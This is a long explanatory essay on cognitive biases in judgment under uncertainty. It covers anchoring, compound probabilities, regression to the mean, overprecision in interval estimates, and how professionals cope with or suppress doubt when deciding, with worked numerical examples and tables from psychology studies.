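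Studies of particular settings have found similar results. *Anchoring in economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, reviewed 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, found that anchors influence legal decisions, but how much seems to depend on the situation. The evidence is weaker that people are swayed by numbers they don't consciously see, since two large attempts to replicate that effect failed in 2021.

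### Plans with many steps

Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring also explains why people misjudge the probability of events with several parts. In a study by Bar-Hillel, people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, putting each marble back before the next draw. One bet was on drawing red once from a bag that was half red, which has a probability of 0.50. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red. Most people preferred this bet to the first, even though its probability is lower, at 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

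People made the opposite mistake when the bet was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was only 10% red. The chance of missing every time is again 0.48, so the chance of winning is 0.52, yet most people preferred the even bet. If they started from the 90% or the 10% and adjusted too little, they would overestimate their chance of winning the first bet and underestimate their chance of winning this one.

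These mistakes would have cost the gamblers very little, since the probabilities differ by only two percentage points. In a long plan the gap can be much wider. The table shows the chance that every step succeeds if the steps are independent.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

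A manager who judges that each of a plan's ten steps is 90% likely to succeed may feel confident about the plan, though it will probably fail. Tversky and Kahneman saw this as one reason why people are too optimistic about finishing projects on time. For the same reason, people underestimate the risk that a complex system will break down. If a machine has 100 essential parts and each has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

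Steps in real plans often depend on each other. A good manager or a generous budget may help with all ten steps, so that they tend to succeed or fail together. The chance that all ten succeed is then higher than 35%, and it could be as high as 90% if the same circumstances decided every step. Simply multiplying the probabilities therefore underestimates the plan's chance of success, but the plan is almost as safe as one of its steps only if the dependence is strong.

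### Why weak evidence calls for moderate predictions

People often predict a number from how good the evidence looks. If a description of a company is very favourable, they forecast a very high profit because that matches the description best. This is another example of representativeness, and people who predict this way ignore how reliable the description is.

Tversky and Kahneman report a study in which people read several paragraphs, each describing one practice lesson by a student teacher. Some rated the quality of each lesson as a percentile (the percentage of teachers who would do worse). Others predicted each teacher's percentile five years later. The two sets of numbers were the same, so a teacher whose lesson was rated 95 would also get a forecast of 95. The people predicting must have known that they could tell little about a whole career from a single lesson, but their predictions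 did not reflect this.

A better forecast starts from the average and moves away from it only as far as the evidence deserves:

prediction = average + correlation × (score − average)

The correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together. It is 1 if one predicts the other perfectly and 0 if one does not help predict the other. This form of the formula applies when both quantities have the same average and spread. Suppose lesson scores and later teaching scores both average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.3. A student whose lesson scores 70 is 20 points above average, so the forecast is 50 + 0.3 × 20, or 56. On a bell curve, a score of 70 is at about the 98th percentile and a score of 56 is at about the 73rd.

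The forecast is lower because a lesson depends partly on things that will not be the same next time, such as the topic or the mood of the class. A lesson that scores 70 may come from an excellent teacher on an ordinary day or from a fairly good teacher on a lucky day. Fairly good teachers are more common, so the teachers who give such lessons are, on average, not as good as those lessons suggest.

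The table gives the average squared error of three forecasting methods, scaled so that always predicting the average has an error of 1.

| Correlation | Forecast as extreme as the evidence | Always predict the average | Use the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, someone who makes each forecast as extreme as the evidence does worse than someone who ignores the evidence and always predicts the average. With a correlation of 0.3, the people who read about the lessons would have made smaller errors by this measure if they had predicted 50 for every teacher.

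If the evidence about all the candidates is equally good, the formula does not change their order, so a head teacher who only wants to pick the best one can ignore it. It matters when the quality of the evidence differs. Suppose one candidate did 20 points better than average in an interview, which has a correlation of 0.3 with later performance. Another did 15 points better than average in a trial month, which has a correlation of 0.6. If the average is 50, the forecasts are 56 and 59, so the school should hire the second candidate, even though the first looked more impressive.

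### Mistaking luck for the effect of praise

The formula reflects regression toward the mean, which Francis Galton documented in the nineteenth century. If two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one are usually less extreme on the other. Children who do best on one version of a test do somewhat worse, on average, on an equivalent version, and those who do worst improve. The children who do best on the second version also did somewhat worse, on average, on the first, so regression does not require a cause such as complacency or extra effort.

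People often invent causes for regression to the mean. Experienced flight instructors told Tversky and Kahneman that trainees usually made a poorer landing after praise for an exceptionally smooth one, and a better landing after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm, but the same pattern would appear if they never spoke. Suppose that landings score 60 on average and that the correlation between one landing's score and the next is 0.4. Landings that follow a 90 will average 72, and those that follow a 30 will average 48.

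This does not show that praise helps or that criticism doesn't. To find out, the instructors would have to compare trainees criticized after a rough landing with trainees told nothing after an equally rough one. Without such a comparison, chance alone will make punishment look effective and praise look useless, because we tend to praise people when they have done unusually well and punish them when they have done unusually badly.

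### The illusion of validity

People become too confident in a prediction when the evidence fits it well, an error Tversky and Kahneman called the illusion of validity. Someone who reads the sketch of Steve may feel sure that he is a librarian, even if the description is brief, unreliable or out of date. Psychologists who interview job candidates often still trust their own predictions, even though they know of the many studies showing that such interviews predict poorly.

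Consistent evidence makes people especially confident. They feel surer about predicting the final grades of a student who got only Bs in the first year than of one who got many As and Cs. However, evidence is often consistent because it contains the same information twice. Suppose that two interviewers' ratings each have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance. If the ratings are unrelated to each other, their best combination has a correlation of 0.57 with performance. If the interviewers notice much the same things and their ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, that figure is only 0.42, so the second interview barely improves the prediction. Yet an employer will probably feel more confident when the interviewers agree.

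### Ranges that are too narrow

Decision analysts often ask experts for a range as well as a best estimate. To give a 98% range, an expert names a low figure that she thinks the true value has a 1% chance of falling below and a high figure that she thinks it has a 1% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, about 2% of true values will fall outside her ranges. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most early studies about 30% did. People with and without training gave ranges that were too narrow, and rewards designed to encourage honest probabilities did not remove the error.

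Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), call this error overprecision. They distinguish it from overrating one's performance and from wrongly believing one is better than other people. A forecaster can be modest about her abilities and right on average but still give ranges that are far too narrow.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, considered whether inconsistency in the width of people's ranges could explain why they miss so often. Suppose that a woman's errors follow a bell curve, and that half of her 80% ranges are half the correct width and the other half are one and a half times the correct width. The narrow ranges will contain the true value 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%. Overall, her ranges will contain it 71% of the time, so she will look overconfident even though their average width is correct.

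Soll and Klayman found that such variation explains part of the problem, but the main cause is that people's ranges are consistently too narrow. Some were only 40% as wide as they should have been. On a bell curve, a 90% range that is 40% of the right width will contain the true value 49% of the time, which is close to the rate of about half that many experiments have typically found.

### How the question changes the range

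Tversky and Kahneman attribute overprecision partly to anchoring. To find the high end of a range, people naturally start from their best estimate and adjust upward, and if they adjust too little, the range will be too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking one group for either the 10th or the 90th percentile of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. People giving these answers were in effect putting the odds at 9 to 1 that the true value was above their 10th percentile or below their 90th. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds that the true values were above or below them.

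If people used the same mental distribution for both kinds of answer, the second group should also have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1. Events that the first group gave a probability of 10% happened 24% of the time, so that group was overconfident. The second group was underconfident, since events it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time.

The anchoring account predicts this result, since people who have to give odds may start from even odds, or from the figure in front of them, instead of from their own best estimate. But the result does not prove that anchoring is the cause, because people could be better at evaluating a figure than at producing one for some other reason. It does show that people don't have a single, settled distribution in mind that a researcher can ask them to report.

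Later experiments confirmed that overconfidence depends on how the question is asked. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the answer, instead of producing the range themselves. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave ranges. People's ranges also improved when they considered the low end and the high end as separate questions.

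Haran developed a method called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), in which people see the full range of possible values divided into intervals and give each interval a probability. A researcher can then calculate a 90% range from the answers. People who use this method give wider ranges that contain the true value more often, and sometimes the bias towards narrow ranges disappears.

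A better range does not necessarily make people less sure of their predictions. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences, then measured their confidence with ratings, probabilities and bets. People who first gave a full distribution were usually more overconfident, apparently because giving it reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected it to make people more cautious.

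People may give narrow ranges partly because they want to be useful. Kevin Dorst and Mandelkern proposed that guesses involve a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Dorst extends this idea to ranges. If someone asks when the first hot air balloon flew, "between 1000 and 2000" is a safe answer but tells them little. On this view, people report narrower ranges than the ones they are 90% sure of.

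This is plausible for trivia questions, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Instead of asking for ranges, Mannes and Moore, in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, measured how far people moved their estimates when errors in one direction were worse than errors in the other. Suppose a traveller thinks each minute of arriving late at the airport is nine times as bad as a minute of arriving early. She should allow enough time to have a 90% chance of arriving on time. If she adds only two minutes to her best guess, she is acting as if she knew almost exactly how long the drive would take. Mannes and Moore found that people adjusted less than they should have, given what they actually knew, even though the task involved no listener who would find a narrow range more informative.

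### What finance chiefs expect of the stock market

Experts can make the same mistake about things that matter to them, not just about trivia. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of quarterly surveys of finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies. The executives forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also gave a low figure and a high figure, chosen so that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below the low one and a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding the high one. About 80% of returns should therefore have fallen between the two figures, but only 36% did.

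The study's more than 13,300 forecasts were not independent, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return and so tended to be right or wrong together. In the first quarter of 2008, shortly before the financial crisis, none of the ranges given by 280 executives contained the return. A few bad years could therefore make sensible ranges look poor.

The narrow ranges are harder to justify. They averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of executives gave a range wider than 42.2 points. Even in the calmest quarters, the ranges contained only 59% of the returns.

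Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the surveys to 2017. The new period had no crash like that of 2008, yet the ranges contained only 24% of the returns. The executives' best estimates were not too optimistic on average. Among the 14,800 forecasts that Boutros and colleagues could trace to a particular person, the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%. But the executives greatly underestimated how far a single year's return could depart from the average.

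The executives learned only a little from their mistakes. After a return fell outside an executive's range, the next range was about 2 percentage points wider. The ranges started at an average width of 12.3 points, so at that rate it would take about 14 misses to reach the 40.6-point width implied by returns since 1950. The adjustments also shrank, from 3 points after the first miss to none by the ninth. Executives whose initial ranges were worst adjusted least. Boutros and colleagues point out that a person who follows Bayes' rule would behave in broadly this way if she began with a strong belief that returns vary little, because she would treat each surprise as weak evidence against it.

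Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, though it is unclear from the data whether overprecision was the reason. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to each survey answered it, so those who did may not be typical. But a separate study of Japanese chief executives, based on 50 years of surveys, found similar miscalibration.

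### Knowing that one doesn't know

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) found in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that the main reason people give narrow ranges is not that they think they know more than they do. Alpert and Raiffa had assumed it was when they urged participants in some of the earliest experiments on ranges to "Admit what you don't know!" and give wider ones.

Their questions were about ordinary quantities that vary from person to person or from day to day, such as how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. The answer is uncertain because workers have different journeys, and also because the person answering may not know what journeys in Philadelphia are like. Someone with perfect statistics would face only the first kind of uncertainty, so everyone else should give a wider distribution than the true one.

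In the first experiment, 594 people spread their probabilities about as widely as the real figures, or slightly less. They were right about how much people and places vary, but they made no allowance for their own ignorance. Their stated confidence was on average 10 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Soll and colleagues told some people the median, which helped them centre their distributions better but did not lead them to make them narrower. In a second experiment, people learned the most common category for some questions but not for others, and this did not change the width of their distributions either.

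The third experiment, with 960 people, isolated the mistake. The researchers divided commuting times and similar quantities into five categories. One group estimated what share of cases was in the most common category, whichever that was. They said 42% on average, close to the true figure of 41%. Another group first picked the category they thought was most common, then estimated the chance that a random case would be in it. They said 41%, but the true figure was 28% because they had often picked the wrong category.

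The second group's answers should have been lower than the first group's. Suppose a woman thinks the most common category holds 41% of workers but is only half sure she has picked the right one, and a wrong category would hold about 15%. The chance that a random worker is in the category she picked is then half of 41% plus half of 15%, or 28%.

People in the second group had some sense of this. Those who were less confident of having picked the right category gave lower probabilities. But the more confident people gave higher ones, and the two tendencies cancelled out on average. Going higher was a mistake, since even someone certain of having picked the right category has no reason to give a probability above the share she thinks it holds. Telling people to be honest about their ignorance will not help much if they already recognize it but don't know how to adjust their estimates for it.

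### Training and mechanical corrections

Some people become well calibrated, including weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who all find out quickly whether they were right. This suggests that feedback should help others too, but the evidence is mixed. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two urban areas had more people and how sure they were of their answers. Participants' calibration did not improve when they were told whether they were right, or when their confidence was also scored.

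Longer courses can change people's answers, though perhaps not in the way their designers intend. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested a three-to-four-hour commercial online course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course taught them to start with very wide ranges, imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, and compare each judgment with a bet. For a 90% range, an analyst imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000: betting that the range contains the answer, or spinning a wheel with a 90% chance of winning. If she would rather spin the wheel, her range is too narrow.

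The analysts' 90% ranges were much too narrow before the course and considerably better afterwards. But the analysts had already been underconfident on true-or-false questions, and the course made this worse. Those who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and had not taught them to judge when confidence was justified. If they had tested only the ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success. Lower confidence is still useful to an organization that knows its experts are overconfident, but it can harm people who are already cautious.

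It may be easier to correct people's ranges than to get people to give better ones. In *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (2022), Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found that hypothetical bets and reasons they might be wrong did little when people used them to revise their first estimates. It worked better to stretch a person's first range automatically and then ask for the distribution again within the wider limits.

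## What people do with doubt when they have to act

People with a good sense of the odds can still ignore them when they decide. A shop owner may believe demand could be anywhere from 3,000 to 7,000 units, then order 5,000 as if demand were certain to be 5,000. To learn what people do with their doubts, some researchers have studied decisions people make in their own work, where nobody gives them probabilities or bets.

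### Doubt that holds up a decision

Lipshitz and Strauss described the reduce, quantify and plug procedure and wanted to know what people do instead. They defined uncertainty as "a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action". Under this definition, uncertainty is a feeling, so two people in the same position can have different amounts of it. For example, a shop owner who feels sure of next month's demand has no uncertainty about it, even if demand varies a lot.

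They traced this doubt to three sources. Suppose a couple want to hold their wedding party in a garden. The couple may lack information because it is too early for a weather forecast. They may have information but be unable to make sense of it, for example if two forecasts disagree. Or they may know all they need to and still be stuck because the garden and the village hall seem equally good. Decision theorists would not usually call this last problem uncertainty, but it can delay a decision just as long.

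Lipshitz and Strauss distinguished five ways of coping with uncertainty, which can be illustrated by a couple choosing between a garden and a hall for an event in June. They can reduce their uncertainty by looking up past weather, asking someone who knows the area or waiting for a better forecast. They can assume that June will be dry because it usually is, and drop the assumption if a forecast contradicts it. They can weigh the pros and cons of the garden and the hall. They can forestall, or prepare for a bad outcome, by hiring a tent in case it rains. They can also suppress the doubt by acting as if the day were certain to be dry, trusting a hunch or taking a gamble.

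### What the officers reported

To see how often people use each strategy, Lipshitz and Strauss studied 102 officers at the Israeli army's staff college, most of them men, with ranks from captain to lieutenant colonel. Before starting a course on decision-making, the officers each wrote about a decision under uncertainty from their own service. The instructions did not define "uncertainty" or "decision-making". Strauss classified every account, and a second judge who did not know the research questions classified 40 of them and largely agreed with her.

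This produced 122 pairs, each a doubt and the officer's response. The full paper gives the number of accounts as 102, while a conference version, Lipshitz and Strauss's *How decision-makers cope with uncertainty* (1996), gives it as 112. The second figure fits the total better, since 102 accounts with one pair each and ten with two make 122 pairs.

| Response | Lack of information | Inadequate understanding | Equally good or bad options | All pairs |
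|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the uncertainty | 7 | 20 | 3 | 30 (25%) |
| Making assumptions | 12 | 13 | 2 | 27 (22%) |
| Weighing pros and cons | 4 | 4 | 15 | 23 (19%) |
| Forestalling | 8 | 13 | 7 | 28 (23%) |
| Suppressing the doubt | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 (11%) |
| Total | 36 | 54 | 32 | 122 |

The officers' responses depended on the kind of doubt they had. They weighed pros and cons in nearly half of the cases where the options seemed equal, but seldom otherwise. They made assumptions most often when they lacked information, and they prepared for bad outcomes about equally often whatever the source of the doubt. They suppressed their doubt in 14 cases, by ignoring it in nine, relying on intuition in three and gambling in two.

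None of the accounts showed an officer putting a number on the uncertainty. Even officers who weighed pros and cons seem to have done little more than count them. Officers chose one of the competing options in 20 cases. In 15 of these, the chosen option had more points in its favour than the other, or fewer against it. In the other five, the officers said they had decided to take a risk or go ahead "no matter what".

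Lipshitz and Strauss interpreted these results fairly favourably, arguing that people match their response to the kind of doubt they face and suppress doubt only when everything else has failed. They were replying to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had written in 1988 that people commonly deal with uncertainty by ignoring it completely.

The study is weak evidence that suppression comes last. When an officer used several tactics against one doubt, Lipshitz and Strauss analysed only the first, so they would have missed any suppression that followed a failed search for information. The officers also all came from one army and gave their accounts from memory, and they may have been reluctant to admit ignoring a doubt or tossing a coin.

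A more basic problem is that the officers had to write about a time when they felt uncertain. An officer who never noticed the uncertainty in a decision would not have remembered that decision as an example. Many of the finance executives who gave such narrow ranges for the stock market may have felt no doubt that could block or delay anything. The 11% is a share of the doubts that people noticed and chose to report, so it doesn't measure how often people ignore uncertainty in general.

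### Police officers, doctors and forestry managers

Van den Heuvel, Alison and Power (2012), in *Coping with uncertainty*, avoided relying on memory by filming police commanders and their advisers during two training exercises in which actors held hostages on a bus in a tunnel. While the police were assessing the situation, they most often responded to uncertainty by seeking information or advice (35% of responses). When they made plans, they most often relied on assumptions (47%), and when they carried them out, they mostly followed standard procedures (45%) or prepared for the worst (32%). One commander, for example, had a getaway vehicle made ready without yet agreeing to hand it over.

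Van den Heuvel and colleagues found only three cases of suppression, all while officers were assessing the situation. They may have missed others, because the officers knew they were being filmed and researchers can't record a doubt that an officer silently ignores. The films also showed that trying to reduce uncertainty can do harm. About a quarter of the responses during planning were searches for more information, which sent the team back to reassessing the situation and left decisions unmade, at least for a time.

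Doctors may need to suppress some of their doubt. For *How Physicians Manage Medical Uncertainty* (2021), Han, Strout and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors and trainees at an American hospital. Some said that constantly double-checking and looking for what they might have missed was distressing, so they also had to limit how much they thought about what they didn't know.

Putting a doubt out of mind is different from failing to plan for it. One emergency doctor said they might tell a patient with unexplained abdominal pain that the most dangerous causes had been ruled out, and advise the patient to try antacids, see a specialist, and come back if a fever developed. A doctor who then stops worrying has suppressed the feeling of doubt but has still prepared for being wrong. Lipshitz and Strauss define uncertainty as that feeling, which makes the difference easy to miss.

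Business managers also say they try to reduce uncertainty first. Riabacke (2006), in *Managerial Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, asked 12 managers in the Swedish forest industry to rank six responses to a risky problem. They ranked collecting more information first, and delaying the decision, avoiding the risk and delegating the decision last. The list did not include ignoring the risk, although managers could add their own answers. Only one manager said he tried to calculate risks. Several said they sometimes disregarded the figures and followed their "gut reaction" when their company was buying another company.

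### How managers think about risk

Riabacke's managers were not unusual in this. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) concluded from earlier studies of executives that managers pay little attention to estimates of probability. Their decisions depend heavily on which performance targets they have in mind. They also distinguish sharply between gambling, where nobody can change the odds, and taking risks, where they expect to improve the odds through skill or better information.

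Much of the evidence came from interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and 129 Canadian and American ones, and from a survey of 509 more. *What Is Risk to Managers?* (Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg, 2023) reports that 80% of the managers in the first set of interviews asked about the worst outcome or the largest possible loss when they assessed an uncertain prospect. Most managers felt risk should be quantified but said they would not do it themselves. Shapira's book *Risk Taking* describes executives building scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. Later experiments also found that people often don't ask for probabilities.

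Asking about the worst outcome can be a sensible way to start, because some losses would ruin a company. But to decide how much to spend on preventing a loss, a manager also needs to consider how likely it is. Believing that skill can improve the odds may lead her to gather information and prepare, but it may also lead her to assume that she can fix whatever goes wrong.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested how managers combine the size of a loss with its probability. They showed 4,287 managers of small and medium-sized Danish companies an imaginary investment with a worst case, a base case and a best case, and varied the figures at random. Managers rated the investment as riskier when the worst case was more likely or more severe. Improving the best case made the investment more attractive but did not make it seem less risky.

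Christoffersen and colleagues found no evidence that a higher probability of loss raised managers' risk ratings much more when the possible loss was larger. It would have if managers judged risk by the average loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Raising the chance of a loss from 10% to 20% adds $10,000 to the average loss if $100,000 is at stake, but $100,000 if $1 million is at stake. Managers seem to use probabilities when given the figures, but to treat a likely loss and a large loss as two separate warnings. However, each manager rated only one imaginary investment, and "risky" need not mean "having a high average loss".

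### Statistics as reassurance

An organization can also suppress uncertainty while appearing to study it. Britain's National Coal Board published large volumes of statistics every year to support its plans, but the economist Ely Devons, in *Essays in Economics* (1961), thought they did little to reduce the uncertainty. He suggested that the Board could not admit, even to itself, that it had no rational basis for its decisions. He compared economic statistics to magic and divination, and wrote that people "rebel against any admission of the uncertainty of our knowledge of the future".

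Devons was guessing at the Board's motives, and a public body may have other reasons to publish figures, such as accounting for its spending. A better sign of ritual is that no result of the analysis could have changed the plan. Even then, the ritual may be useful because it lets people make a necessary decision when they have no better way to choose. The danger is that they, or the public, come to believe the figures justify the choice.

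Lipshitz and Strauss regarded this sort of ritual as suppression, but their three categories of suppression did not include it. They would probably have classified an officer who gathered reports only for show as collecting information, so some of the cases they counted as reducing uncertainty may not have reduced it.

### Ignoring, minimising, averaging and hedging

People who use a single number can handle their uncertainty in very different ways. For example, the shop owner described earlier gives demand a 45% chance of being 3,000 units, a 25% chance of 5,000 and a 30% chance of 7,000, for an average of 4,700.

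| What she does | Example | What would change her plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the uncertainty | Orders 3,000 as if that demand were certain | Another value becoming the most likely |
| Minimises it | Treats the 30% chance of 7,000 as if it were 10%, and orders only a little extra | The same things as for a careful planner, but too little |
| Averages it away | Orders 4,700 | A change in the average, but not a wider spread around the same average |
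| Hedges | Orders 3,000 and pays the supplier to hold 4,000 more for her | A change in the spread, or in the cost of the protection |
| Makes an assumption she is ready to revise | Orders 3,000, checks sales after a week and reorders if they are high | Early sales that contradict the assumption |

The order alone may not show which of these she has done. If she gave 5,000 units a 50% chance and 3,000 and 7,000 a 25% chance each, she would order 5,000 whether she ignored the uncertainty or took the average. Averaging takes account of every possibility and loses only the information about how far apart they are. If she minimises a possibility, she still considers it but gives it less weight than she believes it deserves. If she reduces that weight to zero, she is ignoring that possibility, though she may still take others seriously.

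Someone who relies on an assumption must find out in time if it is wrong, whereas a hedge protects her before she learns anything. People often combine the two. Lipshitz and Strauss describe a 1987 study of fighter pilots by Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre. If a pilot's sensors confirmed a threat but could not identify it, he assumed the worst, because an unfamiliar system was probably new and more dangerous. If the sensors could not confirm a threat, he usually assumed there was none, because evading it would almost certainly expose him to other threats he knew about. Even then, he might speed up a little to hedge against being wrong.

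People can hedge against a risk without estimating its probability. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 strategies from engineering, military science and other fields. Many of them need no precise forecast, such as using several layers of defence, or including a cheap part that breaks first and so saves an expensive one. So the officers didn't necessarily ignore their uncertainty just because their accounts contain no numbers.

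A planner who uses one forecast but keeps a reserve is harder to classify. Suppose she budgets $100,000 to repair a roof and $100,000 to repair some foundations, and adds a 10% reserve to each. She thinks the roof will cost $90,000, $100,000 or $110,000 and the foundations $60,000, $100,000 or $140,000, with each figure equally likely. Lipshitz and Strauss count leaving some resources unused as a way of acknowledging uncertainty, and her reserve covers the roof in every case. But she keeps the same reserve for the foundations, although their cost is less certain, and there is a one-in-three chance that they will cost $30,000 more than their budget and reserve together.

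If the planner added 10% because her office always does, she has allowed for small overruns but ignored that the cost of the foundations is much less predictable than the cost of the roof. She would have kept the same reserve even if the foundations might have cost $200,000. Another planner might consider a reserve of $40,000 for the foundations and decide that tying up the extra money would cost more than a one-in-three chance of having to borrow $30,000. She would set the same budget as the first planner, but she would have taken the uncertainty about the foundations into account.

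## Treating the likeliest possibility as certain

While people are still working out what will happen, before they have to act, they often pick the most likely possibility and reason from it as if it were a fact.

Suppose you see a furry animal in the distance and think there is a 70% chance that it is a rabbit and a 30% chance that it is a skunk. If 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do, the chance that this animal will hop is

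0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.566

Belief digitization is treating the most likely possibility as certain, and the others as impossible, when reasoning further. For example, someone who thinks an animal is 70% likely to be a rabbit, and that 80% of rabbits hop, will say there is an 80% chance that it hops. In effect, she has rounded the 70% up to 100% and the 30% chance that it is something else down to zero. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) uses this example and describes such beliefs as "digital" because they are either true or false.

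A person who digitizes need not be overconfident about the animal. If you ask her what it is, she may say she is only 70% sure it is a rabbit. But she ignores that doubt when she uses the belief to answer another question. Theories of good guesses can explain why she would answer "a rabbit", but not why she would then ignore the chance that it is a skunk.

With two possibilities, the size of the error is easy to calculate:

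error = probability of the ignored possibility × (what the likelier one implies − what the ignored one implies)

For the hopping animal this is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.234, the difference between 0.8 and 0.566. The error is small if the ignored possibility is very unlikely or if both possibilities imply much the same thing. Ignoring the skunk makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether the animal has four legs, but it matters to someone walking a dog. If half of all skunks spray a dog that chases them, and rabbits never do, a dog that chases the animal has a 15% chance of being sprayed, but an owner who digitizes will put the chance at zero.

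### From best guesses to uncertain categories

In the 1970s, psychologists were studying a similar shortcut in problems where people need the answer to one question before they can answer the next. Such problems are common in military intelligence. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, describe an analyst who uses reports of activity to judge the posture of an enemy's forces, then infers from that what they seem to be preparing, and finally judges whether the enemy will attack.

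*The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) gave this shortcut an early name. It showed that people often treat an uncertain answer from one stage as certain when they use it in the next, according to *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty* (Dewitt, Li and colleagues, 2021).

Treating the likeliest possibility as certain can make a weak conclusion look strong. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that enemy troops have moved forward. Troops that move forward are preparing an attack 80% of the time, and troops that stay back 20% of the time. An attack follows 80% of the time if there are preparations and 20% of the time if there are none. The chance of preparations is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and the chance of an attack is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or about 61%. An analyst who assumes that the troops have moved forward and are preparing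 an attack will put the chance of an attack at 80%.

In 1994 Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found the same habit in a simpler task. People saw sets of drawings by different children and then heard about a new drawing, such as a triangle. A boy called Bob had drawn three of the five triangles, so people were about 60% confident that he had drawn the new one too. But when they predicted its colour, they considered only the colours in Bob's drawings and ignored the 40% chance that another child had drawn it.

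In *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Murphy, Chen and Ross give an example in which two children, Federico and Cyrus, have drawn squares, and people predict whether a new square will be striped or black. Ignoring the child less likely to have drawn it can reverse the answer.

| | Striped squares | Black squares | All squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federico | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Cyrus | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 7 | 11 |

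Suppose two children have drawn 11 squares, and someone has to predict whether a new square by one of them is black or striped. Black is the better prediction, because 7 of the 11 squares are black. But one of the children, Federico, drew 7 of the squares, most of them striped, so he probably drew the new one too. Someone who treats that as certain will predict stripes. When Murphy and Ross used problems like this in 2010, only 30% of answers took both children into account.

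### The snails in the lake

An animal belongs to only one species and each drawing had only one artist, so people might treat categories, but not other beliefs, as all-or-nothing. Johnson and colleagues therefore tested how people reason from uncertain explanations. In one problem, a lake has lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. A single kind of snail could have caused both losses, or two other kinds could have caused one each. Participants estimated the probability of each explanation and then the probability that the lake also had bacterial growth.

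Most people thought the single snail more likely. The 72 who never rated it less likely than the two snails gave it an average probability of 66%, and gave the two snails 34%. When bacteria "occasionally" accompanied either infestation, people put the chance of bacteria at 60.2% on average. This rose to 70.6% when bacteria "usually" accompanied the single snail, but was 59.3% when bacteria "usually" accompanied the two snails instead. People had given the two snails about a one-in-three chance, yet what that explanation implied made no difference to their predictions.

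The missing effect would have been small. The single snail had a probability of 66% and moved predictions by about 10 points, so the two snails, at 34%, should have moved them by only about 5. A difference that small is hard to detect when answers vary as widely as these did. Johnson and colleagues also compared people's predictions with those implied by the probabilities people had stated, and again found that predictions moved too little, but the evidence in this experiment was weak.

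A follow-up provided much stronger evidence. It told people the odds were about 65% and 35%, so they didn't have to judge them, and they again ignored the less likely snail. In another version, the researchers also explained that "occasionally" meant about 20% of the time and "usually" about 80%. When people had all four numbers they needed, their answers changed a great deal.

| How often bacteria accompany the snails | Average answer with odds and words | Average answer with all four numbers | Correct answer from the four numbers |
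|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally with either | 66.0% | 34.3% | 20% |
| Usually with the likelier snail only | 71.5% | 64.8% | 59% |
| Usually with the less likely snail only | 60.7% | 48.0% | 41% |

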